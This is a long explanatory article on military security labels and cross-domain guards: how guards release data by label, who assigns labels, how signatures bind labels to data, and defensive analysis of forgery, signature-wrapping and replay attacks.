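# Releasing data on the strength of its security label: what originators' labels can and cannot guarantee, from military guards to AI agents

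## What a security label is and how a guard releases data by it

A guard is a gateway that joins two networks of different sensitivity and passes only the data its release policy allows. Armed forces and intelligence services need guards because people outside their secret networks have a legitimate use for some of the information on them. Suppose an officer on a military mission's secret network writes a one-page report on which roads are open to vehicles. Patrols want the report, but their equipment runs on another network, approved only for less sensitive material. The guard between the two networks has to pass or stop the report without a human reading it.

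Many guards use a report's security label to decide whether to release it. The label is machine-readable metadata stating the report's classification and who may receive it. The officer is the report's originator, meaning the person, program or organisation that creates a piece of data and first assigns its label. If the guard relies on the label without inspecting the text, this is a label-based release, and the decision can be no better than the officer's judgement about the label.

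### What the label contains

Security labels began with stamps on paper, and their central part is still a classification, which is a level on an ordered scale. *Access Control using Security Labels & Security Clearance* (2023), a paper from the messaging software vendor Isode, gives the scale widely used by governments as Unclassified, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A person with a Secret clearance may read anything classified Secret or lower. A marking is the header, footer or paragraph prefix that a human reader sees, and a label is the machine-readable equivalent.

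Levels alone are too coarse, since two people with Secret clearances may work for different governments, so a label can also carry categories. Isode describes restrictive categories (a topic such as biological weapons), where the reader must hold every one listed, and permissive categories, where holding any one is enough. Releasability is usually permissive, so the label lists countries and the reader must belong to one of them. There are also informative categories, which software shows to the reader but never checks.

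The remaining part of the label identifies the security policy, the rules that define what the other values mean. A French Secret clearance does not usually give access to a British Secret document. *SOA Pilot 2011* (Haakseth, 2012), a report from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), describes a label format proposed for NATO and a companion format that ties labels to data. The companion format allows for agreements between countries by letting a document carry both its original label, such as "nation B Secret", and an alternative, such as "nation A Secret", for systems that do not understand the original. The label format also has optional fields for the originator's identity, the date of labelling, and a successor label that takes over at a set time. A successor label suits information such as a convoy's departure time, which is sensitive until the convoy has left.

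### Why secret networks hold material that is not secret

A security domain is a network or system run at one level under one security policy. The military idea of a domain goes back to the Bell–LaPadula model, in which a user may read information at or below her own level and write only at or above it. If the model is followed strictly, no data can move from a high domain to a low one, including the road report.

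It also does not fit how these networks run. Most run in system-high mode, in which staff and software handle everything at the highest classification present unless someone reviews it. Gjertsen (2013), in *Concept for trusted binding of metadata to data*, also from FFI, expected this to continue, because the alternative, a system trusted to keep track of the level of every item inside it, is very expensive to evaluate and certify. He also explained that software on a system-high network can only label automatically at the top level, so a lunch menu typed on a Secret system is labelled Secret. This is over-labelling, giving data a higher or less releasable label than it deserves, and it blocks legitimate sharing. Any lower label requires a person's decision, such as our officer's decision to label the report Restricted.

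Traditionally, someone reviews such a report on the secret side, copies it to a disc or memory stick, and carries it to a machine on the other network. Haakseth notes that people call this the swivel-chair solution, and that it is slow and prone to human error. A data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, can automate transfers into the secret network, but the road report has to go out of it.

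### The release rule, worked through

A guard compares the label with what it knows about the destination. Write the label as a policy *p*, a level *c*, a set of restrictive categories *R* and a list of countries *N*. Write the destination as its policy *p′*, its level *c′*, the categories *R′* that all its users hold, and the countries *N′* whose people use it. The guard releases the object if

*p* = *p′*, *c* ≤ *c′*, *R* ⊆ *R′* and *N′* ⊆ *N*.

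The guard releases data if the two sides follow the same policy, the destination's level is at least the label's, and the destination satisfies the label's categories. If the label lists no countries, the last condition does not apply. According to Isode, one matching country is enough for a single reader. A network that serves several countries needs all of them on the list, because anyone on the network may be able to open the document once the guard releases it. The rule also assumes that levels can be ranked from lowest to highest. Isode points out that some classification schemes lack such a ranking, which is why a clearance in the standard formats lists each permitted classification separately instead of naming only the highest.

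Suppose countries A, B and C share a Secret mission network, and a guard connects it to a Restricted network that only B's soldiers use. Both networks follow the mission's policy, and none of the labels has a restrictive category.

| Object | Level on the label | Releasable to | Level check | Country check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road report | Restricted | A, B, C | met | met | passed |
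| Drone position | Secret | A, B, C | fails | met | stopped |
| Supply list | Restricted | A, C | met | fails | stopped |

Upgrading B's network to Secret would let the guard release the drone position but not the supply list, which B's soldiers are not allowed to have at any level.

FFI tested the level part of this rule in a laboratory in the spring of 2011, using a simulated coalition operation. Haakseth's prototype guard stood between a Mission Secret domain and a Mission Restricted one, where the scenario placed the soldiers' systems because equipment in the field is harder to protect and easier to lose. A program on the soldiers' side requested the positions of friendly forces, and the secret side returned the positions of a vehicle, three soldiers on foot and a drone. The guard's release policy was itself a label, and the guard approved any part of the message whose label had the same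 policy identifier and an equal or lower level. The drone's position was Mission Secret, so the guard removed it and sent the other four. The design also covers categories, but the trial used none, so it did not test releasability. The prototype was experimental, and nobody had evaluated or certified it.

The prototype removed the drone's label together with its position, since soldiers who saw a leftover Secret label would have known that something was missing. It also could not treat unlabelled data as unclassified, so FFI put a default label on the outer layer of each message to keep people from using that layer to carry data out. The paper convention, in which a document takes the level of its most sensitive paragraph, did not suit these messages because their parts are nested, and deleting a part deletes everything inside it. If the outer layer had taken the highest level, the soldiers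 would have lost the whole message because of one Secret position. Haakseth allows one exception, for cases where several harmless parts together reveal something more sensitive. The part that encloses them then needs the higher label.

*Cross-domain communication using an XMPP chat guard* (Haakseth, Brønstad and colleagues, 2017) applies the approach to instant messaging, using a guard that inspects the confidentiality labels on chat messages.

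### Release by label and release by content

A gateway can also ignore labels and examine the data itself. Such a security filter might accept only one message format, check that values fall within set ranges, or search the text for forbidden words. It does not rely on the originator at all, but sensitivity often does not show in the content. Two position reports can have exactly the same form and differ only in whose position they give. A list of open roads may be harmless in most weeks but secret in the week before an advance along one of them. Somebody has to write a test for each reason that data might be sensitive, and do so again for every new kind of message. Haakseth complains that guards built around fixed formats are expensive to create and to change, because each change requires recertification. With a label-based guard, the originator judges sensitivity, and the guard can handle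 any format that carries a label. Many guards both check the label and scan the content.

In *Information sharing across security domains*, Nordbotten, Mancini and colleagues (2015) compared these designs for FFI with each other and with diodes, manual review and terminals that let one user view several domains. They recommend keeping domains isolated unless there is a real need to exchange information. Where data only has to move to a higher domain, they prefer a diode. Where it has to move both ways, they generally recommend a label-based guard but accept a simpler filter in lower-risk cases.

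Their reason is their finding that a label-based guard can protect significantly better than a simpler filter against a human insider or targeted malware trying to get data out from the secret side, "provided that security labels can be trusted to be correct". An insider who knows that a filter looks for certain words can leave them out, or hide a secret in fields that the format permits. Disguising a file this way doesn't get it past a label-based guard, because the file still needs a label that permits release.

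But labels have this advantage over filters only where the labelling step is hard to subvert, and Nordbotten and colleagues concede that assuring this can be a significant challenge in many scenarios. An insider with the authority to label can put Restricted on a Secret file, and a guard that releases Restricted data will then let it through, whereas a crude word search might have caught it. Malware may not need that authority. Gjertsen objects to labelling inside an ordinary application on a system-high network because nobody can be sure enough of what the application is really labelling. If malware slips a secret into a file just before the officer approves it, the file gets a genuine label.

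### Authentic, correct, obeyed

People who say that a label can be trusted may mean any of three things. A label is authentic if the originator it names attached it and neither the label nor the data has changed since. It is correct if its level and categories are the ones the policy prescribes for that data. It is obeyed if the systems that handle the data act on it as the rule requires. Nordbotten and colleagues write that cryptography can secure authenticity, but that getting the labels right in the first place is the more fundamental problem. The same three distinctions apply when software labels the web pages and e-mails that an AI agent reads.

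A label can be authentic and still be wrong. Gjertsen points out that Word and PowerPoint files can hold a lot of hidden information left over from the writing. Suppose the officer made the road report by opening a Secret operations plan, deleting everything except the roads and saving the result. The page looks harmless on screen, so the officer labels it Restricted and adds a digital signature, which ties the label to the file. The signature is valid, but the file may still contain some of the deleted plan. As Gjertsen puts it, "what you see is not necessarily what you sign". Giving data a lower or more releasable label than it deserves is called under-labelling, and it is the error that causes a guard to leak data.

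A correct label may be impossible to authenticate. In the 2011 trial, one signature covered the whole message. When the guard cut out the drone's position, the signature no longer matched, so the guard removed the signature. The labels on the other four positions were still correct, but nobody on the soldiers' network could have verified them. A second guard of the same design further along would have discarded the message because it had no signature.

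Following the rule does not guarantee the other two either. If an intruder swaps the drone's Secret label for a Restricted one, and the guard compares levels without checking who wrote the label, the guard follows its rule and still releases the drone's position to the soldiers' network. A good label also needs software to enforce it. Isode advises that mail servers repeat the label check that the sender's own mail program should already have made, because the infrastructure should not depend on each user's software working properly. The servers and guards need scrutiny too. When FFI surveyed the available products, most ran on operating systems evaluated at level 4 of the seven-level Common Criteria scale for security products, which Nordbotten and colleagues took as a sign that they could not be certified any higher.

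Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2017) judged in *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange* that developers can build guards to a high level of assurance, but that reaching the same assurance in the correctness of the labels "easily becomes a hard problem" in practice.

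## Deciding who may assign a label, and on what grounds

The officer who wrote the road report also chose its label, as is usual. The University of Oslo's (2017) announcement of Kyrre Wahl Kongsgård's doctoral defence noted that users of existing transfer systems have to classify each file by hand, which assumes that they are honest and never choose the wrong label. An organisation that doesn't want to rely on that assumption can have labels assigned by a trained classifier, the computer system in which the document arose, or a program that reads the text. Whoever or whatever assigns a label needs grounds for choosing it.

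### Origin and content

Nordbotten and colleagues recognise two grounds for assigning a label. One is origin, meaning where the data came from, such as a particular network, sensor or earlier document, and the other is content, meaning what a reader could learn from the data.

The origin of data can determine the right label when the content is not enough. A program that knows which transmitter sent a set of coordinates can label the drone's Secret and a soldier's Restricted. Content is the better guide for the lunch menu on the Secret network, which gets a Secret label because of its origin, although anyone who reads it can see that it is harmless.

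On a network that admits nothing above Secret, the origin of data also sets an upper limit on its classification. Labelling everything there Secret will almost never under-label anything, except collections whose parts reveal more together than separately. A lower label needs a further reason, which on a network that mixes levels usually has to come from the content.

The label on a document made from other documents needs to be based on both its origin and its content. A summary of a Secret plan may deserve a lower label than the plan if it leaves out everything sensitive, or a higher one if it brings together facts that were scattered among the plan's annexes. The origin identifies the plan whose sensitive facts the summary might contain, but someone has to read the summary to find out which of them it does contain.

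### The author, the trained classifier and the program that reads

The case for letting the author assign the label is that nobody else knows as much about the document. The officer knows which sources went into the road report and who needs it, and can label it on the spot. However, *Automatic Security Classification by Machine Learning for Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues, 2015) observes that most data on a defence network has no label and that people find labelling it laborious. Authors also have an interest in the result. They may want a label that the guard will pass because the patrols need the report tonight, or the highest label because they fear a reprimand.

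Governments limit the author's discretion by splitting the decision in two. In the United States, only designated officials may carry out original classification, the first decision that a piece of information needs protection and at what level. Many more people do derivative classification in their daily work, applying that decision to new documents that repeat, paraphrase or summarise the information. They often work from a classification guide, in which officials list the subjects of a programme or operation and the level of each. The officer who created the road report and gave it its first label is its originator, but somebody else had already made most of the decisions behind that label.

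Suppose the mission's classification guide puts the condition of public roads at Restricted and the planned route of an advance at Secret. A report on every road in the district is Restricted. If the officer lists only the six roads that matter to the advance, each entry is still about the condition of a public road, but the selection reveals the route. A guide can hardly have an entry for every such selection. An experienced classifier may notice the problem, and has no stake in whether the report goes out tonight. But the classifier knows less about the report's sources than the officer does, and sending every document through a classifier causes delays.

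Neither arrangement helps if the person labelling is disloyal. In *A Security Model and its Implementation*, a memorandum from Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, Wiseman and Harrold (1988) proposed separation of duty as the way to assure the integrity of labels. This means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. If a second officer must agree to every lowered label, a traitor needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The check takes a second person's time for each document, and it adds no protection if both people look at the same falsified screen.

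A program that reads the text costs little per document and applies the same standard every time. Hammer and colleagues argued for such tools because of the volume of unlabelled data, which grows each year. But a document's text may not contain enough information to determine its label. Wiseman and Whittaker, in *A New Strategy For Cots In Classified Systems*, a paper on the British Ministry of Defence's security strategy in the 1990s, thought that the information content of data was very difficult to assess, even for people. Someone may also write the text to fool the program. Kongsgård and colleagues, who built classifiers of this kind with machine learning, warned that naive versions are open to manipulation.

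### Labels from the system where data arose

Gjertsen wanted software to assign as many labels as possible and people to assign the rest. His ideal was a multi-level system, which keeps track of each item's level, but it was too expensive. He instead arrived at a design that splits the work among smaller modules and uses available technology at a reasonable cost.

Some modules are single-level, meaning they hold information of one classification only. Everything made in such a module takes the module's level as its label, so software can attach the label without anyone reading the text. If the engineers who survey roads keep their data in a module that holds only Restricted material, a road report written there is automatically labelled Restricted. The label is correct as long as nothing Secret has entered the module, so Gjertsen requires strong control over the flows between modules, which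 a data diode could help provide. A separate component controls the marking and verifies that the label fits the module. This component needs high assurance, but the rest of the module's software does not.

The old command-and-control system stays as it is, in system-high mode. Single-level modules may send their output straight to it if the system is approved for data that sensitive. The engineers' road report can reach staff on the Secret network this way. Traffic inside the domain needs no labels, because only exports pass through a guard.

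A report that already has a signed label can be stored on the Secret system and later leave as Restricted, provided that nobody has changed it. Gjertsen calls such data "self-protected", because any change breaks the signature. The officer therefore doesn't have to judge the engineers' report again. If the officer combines it with another document, the result is a new object and needs a new label. In a single-level module, the new object is labelled automatically. On the system-high network, it is Secret until someone lowers its label by hand, on a trusted unit outside the ordinary system.

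Multi-level systems have traditionally given each file a single label, set by the most sensitive information in it. Owen, Grove and colleagues (2011) instead labelled individual bytes by origin in *PRISM*, a system from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Their prototype runs a separate, untrusted copy of Microsoft Word for each level. When the officer types a sentence into the Restricted copy, an add-in sends only the change to a small trusted component. The component checks that the change alters nothing at other levels and permanently labels the new text Restricted. The Secret copy then shows the Restricted sentence along with any Secret paragraphs around it, but the component removes those paragraphs from the version it sends to the Restricted copy.

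Owen and colleagues were reacting against systems in which a file's label rises to the highest level of any process that touches it. In such systems, everything soon ends up at the highest level, and users have to keep downgrading files, which is risky. Downgrading is rare in PRISM because people write each passage at its proper level from the start.

This makes the label depend on which window the user chooses. If the officer types the date of the advance into the Restricted copy by mistake, the date gets a Restricted label, even though the trusted component is working as designed. Gjertsen's single-level modules have the same weakness, since a person who knows a secret can type it into the wrong one.

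### What you see is what you mark

Most of the documents people want to export from a Secret network will come from its system-high part, so Gjertsen's design still needs a person to mark them. He moves that step off the ordinary workstation because of how system-high systems are approved. Everyone on such a system is cleared for everything on it and treats all of it as Secret, so nobody has to show that the software keeps levels apart. An officer marking a file on an ordinary workstation would have to rely on that same software.

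The officer judges an image on a screen. The word processor drew that image from a file, and another program passes the file to the signing software, which signs whatever bytes it receives. Malware at any point along this path can make the signed bytes differ from what the officer saw.

Gjertsen proposes a dedicated terminal connected to a small marking function. Designers must strictly control the flows between the two so that nothing can change the document on the way, which assures the user that "what you see is what you mark". How much assurance the marking process needs depends on the security span, the difference in security level between the two domains.

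Malware on the workstation can still alter the report before the officer brings it to the terminal, but the change should now be visible on a screen that the malware cannot reach. This protects a one-page plain-text report well. The protection is weaker for a long staff paper, where a tired reader would miss one altered figure, and weaker still for Word and PowerPoint files with hidden content. Gjertsen asks for strict rules on how the applications for these files are set up, and he thought the problem had received too little attention in existing systems.

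Gjertsen favoured implementing this with a separation kernel, a very small operating-system core that divides one computer into partitions and controls what passes between them. The marking function could run in its own partition and be small enough to evaluate thoroughly. One terminal could then serve modules at several levels, with the kernel controlling the flows in place of dedicated lines and diodes. But in 2013 there was little evidence that such kernels could be approved. Gjertsen knew of one certified product, and the other evaluations had stopped after the US National Security Agency decided to do high-assurance evaluations only of complete systems. His report sketches the concept, but he did not build or test it.

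He also acknowledged that marking by hand conflicts with NATO's aim for its networks, which was to provide timely information at every level of the organisation. An officer can mark a road report each morning, but nobody could mark the position of every vehicle each time it moved, so position data can be released only if it comes from modules that label it automatically.

### Rules that work out the label

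Kongsgard, Nordbotten and Fauskanger (2015), in *Policy-based labelling*, proposed a way to use origin and content together. Their framework builds on attribute-based access control, in which software decides whether someone may open a file by applying rules to facts about the person, the file and the circumstances. The framework uses the same kind of rules to assign labels. The facts can come from analysing the content, from what the user or application enters, from monitoring how information has flowed, and from the context.

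Suppose the mission writes one such rule for road reports. A document may be labelled Restricted if an engineering staff member requests that label, the program that produced the document has opened nothing above Restricted since it started, and a content check finds no terms from a list of Secret subjects. Otherwise the document stays Secret or goes to a person for marking.

The content check may miss leftover text inside the report that the officer cut down from the Secret operations plan. But the flow monitor has a record that the word processor opened the plan, so the rule blocks the Restricted label. The rule also blocks the label for a harmless report that the officer typed from scratch while the plan was open in another window. Yet it allows the label if the officer reads the plan on Monday, restarts the word processor on Tuesday and types the route from memory, as long as the wording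 avoids the listed terms.

How much the rule protects depends on how it combines its conditions. If the flow monitor and the content check each miss one bad document in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, requiring a document to pass both lets through about one bad document in a hundred, while letting it pass either one lets through about nineteen. Requiring both also stops more harmless documents, about nineteen in a hundred if each check wrongly stops one in ten. The mistakes may be related, though, because malware that controls the workstation could mislead both checks at once.

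Trust now rests on several components instead of on one author. The rules must be correct, and the software that applies them must be sound. The flow monitor must track every route by which text can reach a document, including the clipboard. If it runs on the same system-high workstation that Gjertsen would not rely on for signing, an intruder there can give it a false history. The user's input is an unverified claim. In *Security challenges with cross-domain information exchange*, Engelstad (2015) similarly expected the general move from the Bell–LaPadula model to policies built on complex metadata to bring more flexibility, but also a reliance on automatic or semi-automatic tools in addition to the guards.

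### Discretionary labels and sanctioned release

In the 1990s the British Ministry of Defence wanted to run ordinary commercial software in its command systems and to connect those systems to one another. Multi-level systems ruled out the software, and system-high systems ruled out the connections. The ministry's solution became known as Domain Based Security. Wiseman and Whittaker describe a domain as a boundary with a known membership, inside which people may relabel data as they see fit. Data leaves only when a user explicitly approves the export.

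Under discretionary labelling, a user may copy a colleague's Secret document and give the copy a lower label. Under mandatory labelling, the originator's label is a minimum that binds everyone who handles the information later. Wiseman and Whittaker argued that the large safety advantage mandatory labelling seems to offer disappears in use. Mandatory labels tend to rise until data is over-labelled, so every such system also needs a way to downgrade. The system cannot tell whether the data a user is downgrading contains somebody else's secrets, and the records of downgrades usually don't include the data itself.

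In their example of such a record, a user opens the Secret file "Plans.doc" in the morning. In the afternoon the same word processor saves "Expenses.doc", which the system labels Secret because the program has already read a Secret file. The user downgrades it to Unclassified, prints it and deletes it. An honest staff member filing an expenses claim would leave the same record as a spy who had pasted the plans into "Expenses.doc".

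The argument is strong against the systems Wiseman and Whittaker were considering, where labels applied to whole files and logs recorded only file names. It is weaker against a design like PRISM, where text keeps the level at which it was first written and downgrading is rare. But it still applies when someone reads a secret and retypes it.

Labels in the British scheme mainly guard against accidents. If a user sends a document marked for British eyes to a distribution list that includes a foreign officer, software compares the label with the recipients' clearances and rejects the message. Pomeroy and Wiseman (1998) say in *Private Desktops and Shared Store* that labelling prevents accidental compromise and that other measures have to deal with the rest. To prevent accidents, labels must be easy to lower as well as raise, because a label that is too high stops reasonable sharing and one that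 is too low doesn't catch mistakes.

The export step is meant to stop malware. Before data leaves the domain, the user has to confirm the export through a trusted path, an interface that applications can neither imitate nor operate. If a malicious program tries to e-mail a file in secret, the user sees an unexpected confirmation request. The user also confirms the label, in case a program has lowered it just before. Wiseman and Whittaker insist that the question must make sense to the person answering it. A user can judge whether to send a particular e-mail, but not whether to release a network packet.

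They accept that none of this stops a traitor, who will approve the export anyway. Against traitors they rely on personnel procedures, heavy penalties, and archives of exported content, such as all e-mails and printed documents. To limit the damage in advance, they recommend that a domain handling Secret data have no more than about a thousand members, and that nobody in a connected domain have a clearance more than one level below what its data requires.

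The ministry's researchers built a Windows NT prototype called Purple Penelope. A stripe across the top of the screen showed the labels of the current document and the clipboard's contents, and the user could change either with a click. Copying a file from the private store to the shared one brought up a trusted confirmation box. Wiseman and Whittaker reported that the prototype showed secure systems could be usable, but parts were unfinished. Labels on e-mails depended on the mail program working correctly, and nobody had formally evaluated the prototype firewalls that were to join the domains.

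Gjertsen's terminal and the British confirmation box both require a person to approve a release on a protected screen. The box establishes that a person agreed to send this file under this label, but not what the file contains. If malware adds a paragraph of the Secret plan to a report the officer already means to send, the officer will still approve the release. Gjertsen's terminal is meant to prevent this by showing the content itself. The British design relies on stopping malware earlier, by filtering what enters the domain and controlling which software can run there.

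| Who or what decides | Main ground | Who or what must be trusted | Error or attack left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, on an ordinary workstation | Content and knowledge of sources | The author and all the software on the workstation | Haste, disloyalty, hidden text, malware that alters the file before signing |
| Trained classifier with a guide | Content, compared with earlier decisions | The classifier, the guide and the screen | Cases the guide's authors did not foresee, malware, delay |
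| Two people who must agree | Content | At least one of them, and the screen they share | Collusion, a careless second reader, malware |
| Single-level module | Origin | Control of flows into the module, and the marking component | A person typing a secret into the wrong module |
| System-high default | Origin | The network's limit on what comes in | Over-labelling of nearly everything harmless |
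| Person at a trusted marking terminal | Content | The person, the terminal and its marking function | Disloyalty, oversight, hidden content in complex files |
| Program that reads the text | Content | The program and the examples or word lists behind it | Sensitivity that the text does not show, deliberate rewording |
| Rules over origin, content and context | Both | The rules, the software that applies them and every source of facts | Retyping from memory, a false flow history, badly written rules |
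| Any user in a British-style domain, with approval at export | The user's discretion | The user, the trusted path and the export records | Disloyalty, malware that changes a file the user means to send |

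## Binding labels to data and detecting forgery at the guard

The road report may pass through a mail server, a file store and several network links on its way to the guard. Anyone who controls one of them can change the report, its label or both. Haakseth distinguishes between loose and strong bindings of a label to data. A loose binding only records which label belongs to which data, so anyone who can edit the record can change the label. A strong binding adds a digital signature, which lets the guard detect the change.

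### How a signature ties a label to data

A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Software computes a signature from some data and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but cannot produce a new one. To bind the officer's label *L* to the report *D*, the labelling software takes three steps:

1. It computes a hash of the report, *h* = *H*(*D*), which is a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one comma in the report gives a completely different hash, and nobody should be able to find a second report with the same one.
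2. It puts the hash and the label into one record, *B* = (*h*, *L*).
3. It signs the record with the officer's private key, *S* = Sign(*B*).

The guard receives *D*, *B* and *S*. It hashes the report, compares the result with the *h* in the record, and checks *S* against the record using the officer's public key. The hashes differ if someone has changed the report, and the signature check fails if someone has changed the label.

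If the software signed data and labels separately, an attacker could place the road report's Restricted label next to the Secret operations plan, and both signatures would still be genuine. Haakseth therefore requires the signature to cover the data, the label and the binding between them.

The scheme is only as secure as its hash function. The example message in Haakseth's appendix uses SHA-1. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. An insider who prepared such a pair could ask the officer to sign the harmless file, then send the other with the same signature. Nobody has found such a pair for the stronger hash functions now in common use.

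The record that binds a label to its data also has to be stored somewhere. Storing the label or a reference to it inside the data file changes the file's format, which isn't always possible. Storing a reference to the data inside the label doesn't work with older label formats that have no field for it. The NATO research group that drafted the formats in FFI's trial recommended a separate binding object that refers to both the label and the data, so neither has to change.

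### NATO's label and binding formats

Those drafts led to two NATO standardisation agreements, STANAG 4774 for the label and STANAG 4778 for the binding. In 2012 Haakseth reported that approval had stalled while NATO reorganised the committees responsible. The candidate volume of NATO's list of interoperability standards (NATO, 2023) includes Edition A, Version 1 of both, dated 2017 for the label and 2018 for the binding. A supplement from 2020 specifies how to attach labels to particular kinds of data, including e-mail and chat messages. NATO's plans for data-centric security call for a STANAG 4774 label on every data asset.

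Isode (2025) prints a sample label from CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise. The label identifies the exercise's policy by name and by a globally unique number, gives the classification Secret, and lists Australia as the only country to which the data is releasable. Its creation date is in April 2025 and its review date is in April 2034. In the draft format, the number prevails if the two disagree, so a forger gains nothing by changing the name alone.

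NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2018), the text of STANAG 4778, covers how labels and other metadata are bound to data throughout its life. One document can have several labels, each applying to a different part. The signature is optional, and the standard's file type entry in the public register kept by IANA (2023), the body that coordinates technical identifiers for the internet, says to use one "if required". A label can therefore follow both NATO standards without any protection against forgery, so the guard's own policy has to require a signature.

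The register entry also notes that a binding object may contain only a link to the data. A guard that receives one has to fetch the data, hash it and release those same bytes. If it fetches the data again for release, an attacker could replace the file in between.

Software reads the policy behind a label from a Security Policy Information File, or SPIF. The file states which classifications and categories exist, which combinations are valid, how to display them, and which clearances satisfy them. It can also map labels from another policy to local ones. When a user of Isode's mail program chooses Secret, the program greys out the countries that the policy does not allow with Secret.

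The marking that people see can still differ from the label that the guard reads. One entry in Isode's sample catalogue inserts a Secret label releasable to Australia, but its display text is "CWIX-UNCLASSIFIED REL TO AUS". The guard would be stricter than the reader expects. If an Unclassified label were instead displayed as Secret, the guard would release a document that everyone on the secret side expected it to stop, and a signature on the label would not reveal the mismatch.

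### The guard's checks, in order

| Step | What the guard checks | What it should do on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The object has an allowed format, and every part has a label that is valid under its policy | Stop the object without trying to repair it |
| Verify the signature | A signature is present, covers data, labels and binding, and matches | Stop the object and alert the security staff |
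| Check the certificate | A trusted authority issued it, it is in date, and the authority has not revoked it | Stop the object; if revocation data is missing, use a recent copy only up to a fixed age |
| Check the signer's authority | This signer may assign this label | Stop the object and alert the security staff |
| Map the label | The guard's policy has an equivalent for every value | Stop the object and never drop a value it cannot map |
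| Apply the release rule | Level, categories and countries fit the destination | Stop the object, or remove the parts that fail |
| Log | The guard has recorded the decision, the signer, the label and the hash | Stop all transfers until logging works |

FFI's 2011 guard performed some of these steps. It discarded any message with a missing or invalid signature before checking the labels, and it blocked a message if removing a part had corrupted the rest.

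A signature shows only which key made it. To learn whose key that is, the guard needs a certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority that a public key belongs to a named holder for a set period. FFI's guard could reject expired and revoked certificates, but Haakseth left that check switched off in the trial for simplicity. The certificate in his appendix, when decoded, shows an expiry date of May 2010, a year before the trial, so the check would have rejected the example in his own report. It names a program, "nffi-client", as the holder rather than a person.

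Checking for revocation requires recent information. Suppose the authority publishes a list of revoked certificates every midnight, and the guard accepts a list for up to two days. A key reported stolen at noon on Monday is not on the list published that morning at midnight. If the guard then lost contact with the authority, it would accept the key until Tuesday night. Stopping all traffic as soon as a new list is late would prevent the extra day of exposure, but an attacker could then halt traffic by blocking the lists.

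On a secret network, the check on the signer's authority should restrict who may assign low labels, because a label that is too low can cause a leak. Isode's mail program lets users choose only labels for data they may read themselves, so someone cleared for Restricted cannot label a message Secret. That rule would not prevent such a leak, because everyone on the network with a Secret clearance may read Restricted data and could therefore choose that label. The guard needs a list of the keys that may sign each lower label. The key of the engineers' Restricted module might be valid only for Restricted, while an ordinary staff member's key would not be valid for any label below Secret. Haakseth does not describe such a check in FFI's prototype.

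In the trial, cutting out the drone's position invalidated the message's signature, so the guard removed the signature. Haakseth lists two alternatives, dropping the whole message or having the guard sign what remains. If the guard signs again, the next network can verify the message, but the guard's signature then certifies labels that somebody else chose. Signing each position separately would keep the remaining signatures valid, but an attacker could then combine genuinely signed positions from different messages into a picture that was never true.

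A guard's refusals can also leak information. FFI's guard produced an error message whenever it stopped something. If such errors reach the low network, malware on the secret side can send a mixture of valid and invalid messages and encode a secret in the pattern of failures, one bit at a time. The guard should therefore send detailed errors only to the secret side. The pattern of messages that do arrive still carries some information, so the guard may also have to limit how often a program can try to send.

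The checks also depend on the computer that runs them. The 2011 prototype extended an open-source tool for watching network traffic, and Haakseth did not think it could be certified. *A high assurance cross-domain guard for use in Service-Oriented Architectures* (Haakseth, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2015) presents a prototype designed to pass evaluation at level 5 of the Common Criteria. FFI's later chat guard has the same target and reuses the security-critical parts of earlier guards, which makes certification easier. Haakseth and colleagues tested the chat guard and found that it might be too strict, because it stopped messages that users needed.

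Heckman, Schell and Reed argued in *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* that most guards on the market ran on operating systems too weak to protect them. An attacker who subverts the operating system can send data around the guard's checks. The US government's list of approved cross-domain products had 28 entries in January 2012, 19 of them devices for transferring data. From a cursory examination, Heckman and colleagues judged that most of the 19 used low-assurance technology. They had an interest in that judgement because they were proposing a rival product from their own company, Aesec.

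In their design, the operating system enforces the order of the checks. It does this with an assured pipeline, in which each process can receive data only from the process before it and pass it only to the one after it. The operating system labels every process and buffer, and a process outside the guard lacks the label needed to write into the guard's buffers. An object cannot skip a check, because no other route leads to the low network. Heckman and colleagues were sceptical of separation kernels, on which FFI had planned to base its certified guard. They argued that such kernels spread enforcement of the policy across the whole system, which could make certification difficult.

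### Removing, changing and moving a label

An attacker on the file server could try to get the drone's position past the guard by deleting its Secret label. A guard that stops unlabelled data would block the position if no other label applied to it. But the example message in Haakseth's appendix also has a default label for the whole message, at the lowest level, which would still apply to the position. The signature reveals the deletion because it covers the labels as well as the data. The attacker may delete the signature too, so the guard has to reject unsigned messages, as FFI's did. If the labelling program itself omits the drone's label and then signs the message, the signature will be valid and the guard will have no reason to block the message.

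Next, the attacker changes the drone's label from Secret to Restricted, and the signature no longer matches. But the attacker, like any ordinary user of the network, may have a genuine key and certificate. Signing the altered message with that key produces a valid signature from a real member of staff, so only the check on the signer's authority will stop the message.

Moving a label from the road report to the operations plan fails because the plan's hash differs from the one in the record. An attacker can sometimes get around this check by exploiting how the guard finds the data. In XML, the text format of these messages, a signature may cover only certain parts and identify them by name. The attacker moves the signed part to a place in the message that other software ignores, and puts a new part with the same name where the guard looks for the data. The signature checker approves the original,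 while the guard releases the new part. Security researchers call this signature wrapping. Signing the whole message, as in FFI's trial, prevents it. So does having the guard release only the exact bytes it has verified.

### Replaying an old object

Suppose the officer labels a list of open roads Restricted and signs it. Two weeks later, staff choose one of the roads for an advance, and the same list becomes Secret. Anyone who kept the signed original can still send it to the guard. The signature matches, the officer had the authority to assign the label, and the bytes have not changed, so a guard that checks only these things would release the list. An old report can also harm the people who receive it, if patrols mistake last month's list for today's.

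A guard cannot detect a replay by checking the signature. It could keep hashes of everything it has released and reject repeats, but it would also block legitimate second copies and would miss an old object that nobody had sent before. It could instead reject any label older than a set number of days, but it would need a reliable clock and would have to require the creation date, which is optional in the NATO format. The review date does not serve this purpose, since Haakseth describes it as a prompt for someone to look at the label again. In Isode's sample, it is nine years after the label's creation.

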